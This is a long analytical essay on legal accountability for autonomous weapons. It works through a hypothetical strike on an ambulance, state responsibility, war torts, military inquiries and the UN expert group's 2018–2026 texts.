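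Attribution is fairly easy when regular armed forces launch a weapon. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, as the state's own. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik et al., 2026) concludes that autonomy does not change this, because the rule does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the act. Attribution is much harder when a state acts through a militia, because a court may then require proof that the state had effective control over the operation. The ambulance case involves no militia. The commander was an officer and the munition belonged to the state, so the strike was the state's act.

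Breach is harder to establish. Humanitarian law tolerates some civilian deaths, so the deaths alone do not prove a violation. The state would say that it took reasonable precautions and made an honest mistake. The families' best reply would be that nobody had tested the software on civilian transmitters. Boutin adds that a state can breach its obligations before it uses a weapon, for example by failing to check whether the weapon can comply with humanitarian law, even if no damage results. On that view, the state may already have been in breach when it bought the munition.

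A state that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation. It must restore the earlier situation where possible, and otherwise pay compensation and acknowledge or apologise for harm that money cannot make good. This duty is hard to enforce because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. As of 2016, only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted it in advance, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Victims' families could not bring a case themselves and would have to persuade their own government to do so.

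The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is the closest precedent that Crootof discusses. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system could operate autonomously, but the crew authorised this launch, so the system was not acting as an autonomous weapon. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States contested the court's jurisdiction. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault, and the court never ruled on why the crew had fired.

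The families of the ambulance crew could instead sue in the attacking state's courts. Human Rights Watch thinks they would almost certainly fail if that state were the United States. The military is immune from claims over wartime combat, acts abroad and policy decisions, which probably include the choice of weapons. A manufacturer has similar protection if it followed the government's specifications and did not mislead the government. Even without these immunities, the families would need expensive experts to show that the software was defective.

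Civilians harmed in war are more likely to receive a voluntary payment from a state than to win a court judgment against it. The United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Such payments can help, but the state decides whom to pay and how much explanation to give.

### The proposal for war torts

Crootof proposes replacing that discretion with a duty. In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek a remedy, such as careless driving that injures a pedestrian. A "war tort" would be a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. An act could be both a war crime and a war tort, just as an assault can lead to both a prosecution and a claim for damages.

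| | War crime | War tort involving an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious violation, committed intentionally or recklessly | A serious violation, whatever anyone's state of mind |
| Who answers | An individual | The state that used the weapon |
| Forum | A national or international criminal court | A new international tribunal, or national courts |
| Result | Punishment | Compensation or other reparation |

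Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for harm caused by autonomous weapons, so that a state pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Its only defence would be to prove that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. Domestic law often treats dangerous activities this way. Strict liability shifts the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault from the victims, who bear it under a negligence rule, to whoever chose the activity. This gives a state a reason to use such weapons less often as well as more carefully. Victims' families would also not have to find the mistake in millions of lines of code.

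Crootof argues that the state should pay because it is best placed to make its weapons safer and can afford to compensate victims. The state would stand in for the designer, the manufacturer and the commander, so the problem of many hands would not delay payment. Crootof thinks the best forum would be a specialised tribunal set up by treaty, where independent representatives could bring cases for victims whose governments would not. A single state could also open its own courts to such claims, but Crootof thinks this would cause political conflict.

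The ambulance families would have a good chance before such a tribunal, but strict liability might help them less than it seems to. It still applies only to serious violations of humanitarian law. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, the families must again prove that someone took too little care, which is the difficulty Crootof wanted to avoid. A treaty could solve this by making the state liable whenever an autonomous weapon hits a protected person or object. Crootof raises the idea of compensation for all unanticipated civilian harm but leaves it for later work.

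The definition of an autonomous weapon would also matter a great deal, since Crootof suggests that negligence may be the better standard for other weapons. Strict liability might not apply if the same classifier ran at headquarters and an officer approved the strike. A ministry could lower its legal risk by adding a person who approves every target in a few seconds.

Dickinson finds it unclear what war torts add to existing law, since states are already responsible for violations that are not crimes. Strict liability would be an addition, at least with a broad trigger. Dickinson's more serious objection is that few international courts could hear such claims and states seldom bring them. Crootof's tribunal would address this, but states would have to create it, and they do not seem to have done so in the ten years since Crootof proposed it.

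Crootof gives two reasons why states might agree to the proposal. First, states resist moral blame more than payment. The United States offered money soon after the Iran Air disaster but would not accept that it had committed a crime. Second, public anger after a disaster would otherwise lead courts to stretch criminal law. The aftermath of Hawija counts against both reasons, since the Dutch government refused to compensate individuals and public anger led to an inquiry instead of a prosecution. Environmental law is also discouraging, because states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage and few have entered into force.

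Nayak and colleagues apply a similar idea to autonomous cyber weapons. Under their model treaty text, a state that authorises such a weapon is responsible for the harm the weapon does within the limits of that authorisation. To escape responsibility, the state must show both that the weapon was under enough human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. They measure control with a score from 0 to 1, a weighted average of how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the weapon and how much time the state has to step in. The ability to override counts for 0.30 of the total, so a weapon that nobody can recall scores at most 0.70, below the threshold of 0.875 in their main example. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and a court would have trouble defending them. The reversed burden of proof is more useful. If it applied to the ambulance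 strike, the state could not escape responsibility, because the munition stayed within its programmed limits.

In the 11 documented cases in their survey of cyber operations, investigators could usually identify the state behind the operation fairly well, but compensation and legal consequences were almost absent. Clearer rules on attribution would not have fixed this lack of enforcement.

Human Rights Watch raises a different objection, that compensation without fault is not accountability because it neither punishes anyone nor shows that justice has been done. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires explanation but not punishment, and strict liability could make explanation less likely. If fault is irrelevant, a ministry can compensate the families without explaining, for example, why nobody tested the software. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the state to disclose its investigation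 as part of the remedy.

### Military investigations and inspectors

Armed forces already have ways to find out what went wrong without proving a crime. Dickinson calls these "administrative accountability" and thinks the debate has neglected them. They include commanders' inquiries, boards of officers, inspectors general and civilian advisory committees. They can lead to penalties for individuals, such as a reprimand, loss of pay or removal from command, or to changes in training and procedures.

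Dickinson's main example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. A crewed gunship, not an autonomous weapon, carried out the attack. The gunship had taken off early, before receiving the list of protected sites. Its video link failed, and enemy fire disturbed its targeting system. Troops on the ground confirmed a target they could not see. Senior officers had the target's coordinates and the list but did not notice that the target was on it.

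An Army investigation concluded that some of those involved had violated the law of war but not committed war crimes. Sixteen people, including a general, received penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command. The defence secretary also ordered reviews of training, rules of engagement and command systems. A criminal court would have had difficulty with such a series of mistakes, but an administrative inquiry could examine each one.

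Such inquiries are not entirely optional. Dickinson argues that the Geneva Conventions oblige states to suppress all violations, including those that are not crimes, and that disciplinary measures are one way to do so. But the treaties do not specify what form an inquiry must take. Commanders often decide whether to hold one and what to do with its findings, and the proceedings may be secret. The military lawyer Eugene Fidell criticised the Kunduz investigation for this reason and recommended a court of inquiry, which could have been held largely in public. Australia's boards of inquiry generally sit in public and can compel some civilian witnesses to testify.

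An administrative inquiry is the forum most likely to produce consequences for the ambulance strike. It could reprimand the commander for not asking about ambulance routes, find that the operator did nothing wrong, and recommend new tests and a software update. It would have less power over a designer who worked for a private company. The families would probably receive a summary, and perhaps a payment, but would have no right to question anyone. Dickinson recommends a Pentagon directive on incidents with autonomous weapons, and more independent and open proceedings. Both would help, especially if the directive required an inquiry after any strike on a protected person or object.

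### Whether the law has a gap

Human Rights Watch considers existing law inadequate and called in 2015 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argues that punishment deters future crimes and recognises the wrong done to victims, and that international law requires states to prosecute serious violations. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) restates the problem in terms of victims' right to a remedy and extends it to police use. It adds that AI-based systems may reach decisions in ways that operators cannot understand, which makes it harder to convict the operators. It also argues that civil claims against developers face legal obstacles.

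Other lawyers think existing law is adequate. *Out of the Loop*, by Schmitt and Thurnher, responded in 2013 to an earlier Human Rights Watch report. Crootof quotes its view that a ban was premature because no such weapons had yet moved past the design stage, and cites it on commanders' liability for failing to stop war crimes they know about. The Heritage Foundation's *A Manual Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* urged the United States in 2016 to keep resisting a ban. The US government likewise sees no need for a new standard. Crootof does see an accountability gap, but agrees that it does not make the weapons unlawful, because a weapon's legality has never depended on whether someone can be punished for its effects.

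Defenders of existing law are right that it covers reckless commanders and, in principle, states. Their argument is weakest on enforcement, because responsibility does little for victims if no court can examine it. Human Rights Watch is right that a weapon could do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it deliberately, yet nobody could be convicted. But the duty to prosecute applies to crimes, and there may be no crime if no human had a guilty mind.

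The size of the gap depends on what a human would have done in the weapon's place. In Sparrow's example, the machine replaces a pilot whom a court could have convicted. But if a pilot had honestly mistaken the ambulance's transmitter for a radar, a war crimes court would probably have acquitted the pilot. In that case, replacing the pilot with an autonomous weapon deprives the families of little in criminal law. With or without a pilot, they would have no court in which to make the other state explain itself.

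## The United Nations text on autonomous weapons, 2018 to 2026

A treaty could require the attacking state to explain the strike to a body outside its own armed forces, something the ambulance crew's families probably would not get through the courts. In September 2026, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed on what an instrument about autonomous weapons might contain. Since 2018, the group has been much clearer that a machine cannot be held accountable than about who may demand an account.

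### The guiding principle of 2018

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) does most of the convention's work on this subject. In 2018 it listed possible guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*, the group also reiterated that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The convention's parties included the principles in the report of their 2019 meeting.

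The claim about machines is right, because a munition fails van de Poel's capacity condition. But the word "since" presents the principle as an inference, and the conclusion does not follow from that claim. Sparrow also thinks a machine cannot be responsible, and he concludes that nobody can be responsible for some deaths. The experts' conclusion needs a further premise, that somebody must always be responsible, and states would have to make that true through their own arrangements. The principle therefore works better as an instruction to states than as a description of what happens when they use such weapons.

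The principle requires little. Under it, a ministry could not close the ambulance case by blaming a software mistake, but it could comply by naming almost any human. The principle also leaves open whom that person must answer to and what they must explain. The group's 2023 report was more practical. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the report's conclusions included that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and should train operators adequately. These are useful forms of *ex ante* control, but they do not give anyone a right to an explanation.

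### The draft of December 2025

The parties then gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a draft that he kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts called "boxes". States had agreed on it only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

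Diplomats pay close attention to the verbs in such texts. "Must" usually marks an obligation that states accept, while "should" marks a recommendation. A provisional draft binds no one, but the choice of verb shows how much states were prepared to accept.

| Subject | Box | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | III | "prohibited" |
| Making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | III | "shall refrain" |
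| Human judgement and control | III | "is needed"; states "should" ensure it |
| Considering these rules in design, development and use | III | "must" |
| Legal review, testing, training, measures against automation bias | IV | "should" |
| Individual accountability | V | "must" |
| Understandable displays, instructions and training | V | "should" |
| Preventing and suppressing violations | V | "must" |
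| Investigating incidents | V | "must" |

Box I describes autonomous weapons in terms close to the American definition and includes weapons for which a human sets the target parameters. Box II repeats that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines".

### Box III: judgement and control

Box III prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires "in the circumstances of their use". It is debatable whether this would have prohibited the launch that killed the ambulance crew. Nobody foresaw that the munition would mistake the ambulance's transmitter for a radar, but a simple test would have revealed it. The state could argue that the effects were therefore foreseeable and that its staff had merely been careless. The families could reply that the commander could not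 have anticipated the effects in the circumstances of that launch, because no such test had been done. The families' reading would protect civilians better, because it would make adequate testing a condition of lawful use.

The standard of control is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should ensure it through five measures:

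- The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including through machine learning during the mission.
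- People can deactivate it in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The ambulance strike could have happened with nearly all of these measures in place. The commander set a perimeter, a time limit and a type of target, and the munition changed none of them. Because the fourth measure says "and/or", a munition that destroyed itself after 40 minutes would meet it even if nobody could recall the munition. The commander also restricted the munition to military objects, although the software misapplied the restriction. Only the second measure was clearly missing, because the commander could not adequately anticipate effects that nobody had tested for.

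Box III also requires states to take all of these prohibitions and measures "into account" when they design, develop and use the weapons. This requirement is weaker than the word "must" suggests, because a ministry can take a measure into account and then decide against it, though it would still need a reason to give any forum that asked.

### Box IV: review, testing and training

Box IV applies a single "should" to all its measures. States should review whether international law would prohibit a weapon, and repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets. They should test weapons, including in realistic simulations, and train people in the chain of command to understand what the weapons can and cannot do. They should try to prevent automation bias and unintended bias, for instance in data sets.

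The weak verb is odd for legal reviews, because states that have joined the First Additional Protocol must already conduct them. The draft allows for this by presenting the list as an addition to states' "legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued for deleting that phrase because the measures themselves should become legal requirements.

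Testing was the measure that mattered most for the ambulance. The Pentagon's directive is stricter on testing than the UN text, because its testing rules bind the department and senior officials have to see the results. But even a recommendation can help a forum afterwards. A court deciding whether the state took reasonable precautions could ask why it had skipped a test it had agreed states should carry out.

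### Box V: responsibility and accountability

Box V begins with an expanded version of the 2018 principle. States, parties to conflicts and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" under international law for their decisions about these weapons, because neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to a machine. This improves on the 2018 version by covering the state as well as the people who work for it. It also concerns decisions rather than outcomes. If a weapon struck an ambulance, the commander would have to answer for launching it and the minister for buying it, though neither chose the target.

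Under the next, narrower paragraph, states must ensure "individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. This helps to prevent an armed force from apologising collectively instead of holding anyone accountable. But judging individuals has disadvantages when many people contributed to the outcome. A state could reprimand the operator and claim to have complied, though Elish would probably see that as a moral crumple zone. The paragraph does not direct attention to the designer or the officials who bought the munition.

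Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the March session that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. This is plausible if accountability means deserving blame, but too strong if it means owing an explanation. A commander who launched a munition with no recall link could still explain the choice of area, and would have more to explain than one who had kept a link. During the final negotiations, Panama argued more carefully that human control is needed to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime.

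The text again uses "should" for displays, instructions and training, although their stated purpose is to promote responsibility and accountability. It returns to firmer wording for violations, which states must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress. This duty largely repeats existing law. States must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law.

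### Who the forum is

The clause on investigations contains most of what Bovens requires for accountability. An investigation can produce an explanation, and "appropriate action" covers consequences. But the clause requires only an internal forum, and the draft does not specify to whom an investigator must report.

The draft allows "internal" to mean internal to the state or internal to the armed forces. A state could therefore give the task to a civilian prosecutor or a parliamentary committee, either of which would have some independence. But it could also let the superior who approved the search area receive the report on the ambulance strike and take no further action. The draft also leaves the state to decide whether an incident "may involve" a violation, and so whether the duty to investigate applies.

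Two cases involving ordinary weapons show how little this clause might demand. The Dutch armed forces had an internal mechanism in 2015, and their after-action report on Hawija reached a prosecutor outside the chain of command, which is more than the draft requires. But the report omitted the suspected civilian deaths. The Pentagon's unpublished investigation of the school strike in Minab could also satisfy the clause if the missile had been autonomous and appropriate action followed, even though neither the victims' families nor their government would have a right to see it.

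States have good reasons to hold parts of an investigation in private. Witnesses may speak more freely, and a state at war will not show its targeting data to the enemy. These reasons do not explain why a state should be free to withhold the conclusions.

### The last week of negotiations

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two further stages between the December draft and the final week, a new rolling text in June and a draft report in July. The group met again on 31 August and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. On the last afternoon, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline. By then, states had changed several passages that matter for accountability. (The UN's transcripts of these meetings come from speech recognition, so quotations from them may not be exact.)

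| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text as the group revised or adopted it in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one weapon system | A "functionally integrated combination" | A combination of parts "operating together" |
| The human role | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
| Applicable law | "international law, in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict |
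| Legal reviews | "should" | "must" |
| Understanding the weapon | People understand its capabilities and limitations | People *can* understand its use and anticipated effects |
| Manufacture and transfer | "shall refrain" | The chair removed the paragraph |
| Investigations | "effective internal mechanisms" | The chair cut the paragraph to its "essence" |

#### What counts as an autonomous weapon

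In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari analyses the new description of the weapons. Under the older wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to function. A weather station that supplied data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. Sari doubts the chair's view that the new phrase, "operating together", means much the same. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that find and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. If being *capable* of contributing is enough, a state might have to review many items that are not weapons themselves.

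That could help accountability. Suppose a headquarters computer can classify a transmitter and fire a missile at it unaided, but a setting requires an officer to click "approve". According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, the computer and the missile could together be an autonomous weapon system even while officers approve every strike. A state could answer that the system cannot act alone while the setting is on. If a person has to enter the coordinates into the missile, the text does not cover the software, just as it does not cover the systems in Gaza and Iran, as far as their users have described them.

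The adopted description applies to systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The radar-hunting munition is covered because it can kill people, even though its purpose is to destroy equipment. The chair also recorded that a weapon falls outside the description if people have selected a particular group of targets, such as one formation, but not if they have only named a class of targets and left the weapon to choose within it. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

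#### "Control and human judgment"

The most disputed change was the reordering of "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally covers both nouns in the first version, but in the second it can be read as covering only judgment, so control might also come from a timer or a geographic limit in the software. Under the engineer's definition, the guidance loop that steered the munition into the ambulance also counts as control.

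A United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate shows why some states wanted the change. Israel thought the old phrase could easily be read as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require, and that what matters is human judgement in applying the law. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Greece could accept it because the proposed text made clear that humans exercise the control, and Canada could accept it if humans still decided how much control was necessary. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both nouns.

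Ireland proposed that people should retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this would imply constant human control, which is impossible when an air-defence system has only seconds to act. The objection is sound for air defence but much weaker for a munition that circles for 40 minutes. A text that covers both needs either different rules for each or a standard vague enough to fit both, and the negotiators mostly chose a vague standard.

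The International Committee of the Red Cross made the most useful argument in this dispute. It told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A commander can do this without a radio link to the weapon by choosing a small area and a short time. The ambulance strike would still fail the test, because the limits did not exclude an effect that nobody had anticipated. The Red Cross regarded the measures in the draft as a mandatory minimum. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

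The word order probably matters less than these disagreements. If humans must decide which controls are sufficient, a forum can question them about that decision whether or not the text calls the controls human. If the measures are optional, a commander can answer that the chosen limits seemed appropriate in the context, and a board will have little basis for judging that answer.

#### Which law applies

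The December draft refers to international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. In the final week, the United States proposed wording from the convention's preamble, which refers to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. Britain and Canada could accept this. Israel feared that the draft's broader phrase would bring in obligations from other fields of law. Bangladesh wanted to keep the broader phrase, and Human Rights Watch did too because it included human rights law.

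When the chair presented the adopted report, he used the narrower phrase. This change could affect accountability more than the order of "control" and "judgment". Human rights law can require an effective investigation of a killing and a remedy for the family, and a European human rights case led Dutch prosecutors to ask commanders to report suspicions as well as established facts. Under the new wording, lawyers can still argue that parts of human rights law apply in armed conflict, but families have one more point to argue before anyone has to explain a strike.

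#### Traceable and explainable systems

Roughly, a system is traceable if investigators can follow how it reached a decision, and explainable if people can understand why. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants at a January 2026 consultation complained that the December draft omitted previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Such language returned in the summer, and Human Rights Watch listed provisions on "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable" systems among those worth preserving.

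Some delegations objected to it because they did not regard these as agreed terms of humanitarian law. Others pointed out that the terms have separate technical meanings. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation suggested that a system needed only to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. On 3 September, the chair added an explanation of the disputed terms. He also changed the requirement so that states would ensure that people *can* understand the weapon, because actual understanding is hard to guarantee. When he presented the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, but did not mention traceability or explainability.

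Understanding a weapon's anticipated effects helps a commander before an attack, while traceability helps an inquiry afterwards. The radar-hunting munition could meet the requirement on anticipated effects if its manual described how it responds to civilian transmitters, yet it could destroy every record of its decision when it exploded. Without a firm rule on traceability, the text would do little to prevent what Verdiesen calls a technical accountability gap.

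#### Reviews, transfers and investigations

The wording on legal reviews became stronger, and by 4 September the paragraph on them used "must". But the chair had amended it to accommodate states' different national obligations, and Turkey immediately interpreted it as requiring nothing of each state beyond its existing obligations.

According to a United Nations (2026) transcript from the day before adoption, the chair also removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk of such weapons reaching other users. The deletion matters because the paragraph was one of the few that could have drawn attention to a supplier. If one state had built the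 munition and another had launched it at the ambulance, a forum might well want to question both.

The chair also shortened a paragraph near the end to only what was necessary, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The paragraph is in the same position as the December clause on investigations. That clause already left the investigation to the state that launched the weapon, so it seems to interfere little. Some states evidently thought even a requirement to have effective internal mechanisms went too far.

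### What states and campaigners wanted

States disagreed mainly about whether the agreed elements should lead to a treaty. In March 2026, Reuters reported, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the United States and Russia were among those opposing new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. The chair told Reuters that others saw accountability gaps in existing law, which places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The American preference for "judgement" over "control" also comes from the view that existing law is sufficient.

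Russia set out its position in September at the meeting that prepared the convention's Review Conference, according to a United Nations transcript. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and thought these weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to choose its form. Under that approach, another state could hardly complain that the munition's controls were inadequate, because the state that launched it would also have set the standard. China supported the continued development of rules within the convention and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, without committing itself for or against a treaty.

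Turkey joined the consensus only after placing a long statement on the record. It understood the paragraphs with "must" to reflect existing obligations and to apply to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. This matters because Turkey has not joined the First Additional Protocol. Turkey also denied that "control and human judgment" created a new legal standard or required constant direct control, and it rejected any reading that would require states to share source code or training data. Its commercial and military concern about sharing is understandable, but a forum may need this material to establish why a classifier mistook an ambulance for a radar. Giving cleared experts confidential access would meet most of the concern.

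On the other side, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states by August, including 66 parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that the result was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. It still called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that more discussion would not settle the questions the experts had left open.

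Human Rights Watch similarly judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. It also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as does the Red Cross. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting systems designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars but not a house that fighters are using. In the same paper, the ICRC urged states to keep the elements of the draft report as a baseline.

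Such limits would reduce the number of mistaken strikes and make many of the rest easier to judge. Investigators can establish fairly objectively whether a vehicle was a radar, but they may argue for years about whether a person was a fighter. The limits would not have protected the ambulance, because a radar is a military objective by nature and the munition misidentified the ambulance as a radar.

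### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. The convention works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block a decision to negotiate a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, an overwhelming majority of states wanted such a decision. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year.

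The all-night talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. The conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding. The Guardian attributed the failure to Russian objections, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both American and Russian opposition. Both states had opposed binding rules for years, so the accounts differ mainly over who blocked the mandate that night.

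To "elaborate" an instrument is a step beyond formulating its possible elements. But the states that weakened the text in September can refuse to strengthen it before 2028, and any state that dislikes the result can block its adoption. The majority could move the negotiations to a forum that does not require consensus. That would probably produce stronger rules but leave out some of the states most likely to use the weapons.

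### After a mistaken strike

Suppose a state that had accepted each of these formulations launched the munition that killed the ambulance crew. Under the 2018 principle, the state would have to accept that humans remain responsible, but it could do so in one sentence at a press conference, without opening an inquiry.

Under the December 2025 draft, the state would have to do considerably more. Ambulances are protected in war, so the destruction of one "may involve" a violation, at least until someone establishes how it happened. The state would therefore have to investigate, report and take appropriate action, whereas under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 a software update could be enough. A competent investigator would discover that nobody had tested the software on civilian transmitters, and the commander and the designer might both have to explain their actions. The state could still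 classify the report and tell the families that it regretted the accident.

The September 2026 text would require no more, since the chair shortened the investigation clause and did not add a forum. On Turkey's reading, it could require less of some states than of others. If two allies used the same munition in the same operation and made the same mistake, but only one was bound by the First Additional Protocol, the text might require different things of them afterwards. Even a state that accepted the widest reading would be making only a political commitment, because the experts' report creates no legal obligations of its own.

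The instrument due by 2028 could change this with a few additions to the clause on investigations. States could agree to preserve the weapon's records, publish at least a summary of their findings, and send those findings to the government of the people they killed. States could also report serious incidents to a regular meeting of the parties, where other states could question them. That meeting would be a forum in Bovens's sense if it could express a judgement that damaged a state's reputation, even if it could not punish the state.

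None of these additions strictly requires a treaty. A non-binding instrument that politically committed states to answering questions in front of one another would probably produce more explanations than a treaty that left every investigation internal. A treaty would still be better for the families if it let them or their government insist on an answer, because a state can abandon a political commitment just when the question becomes embarrassing. But either instrument would need the agreement of the states that objected in September to interference in their "internal matters".
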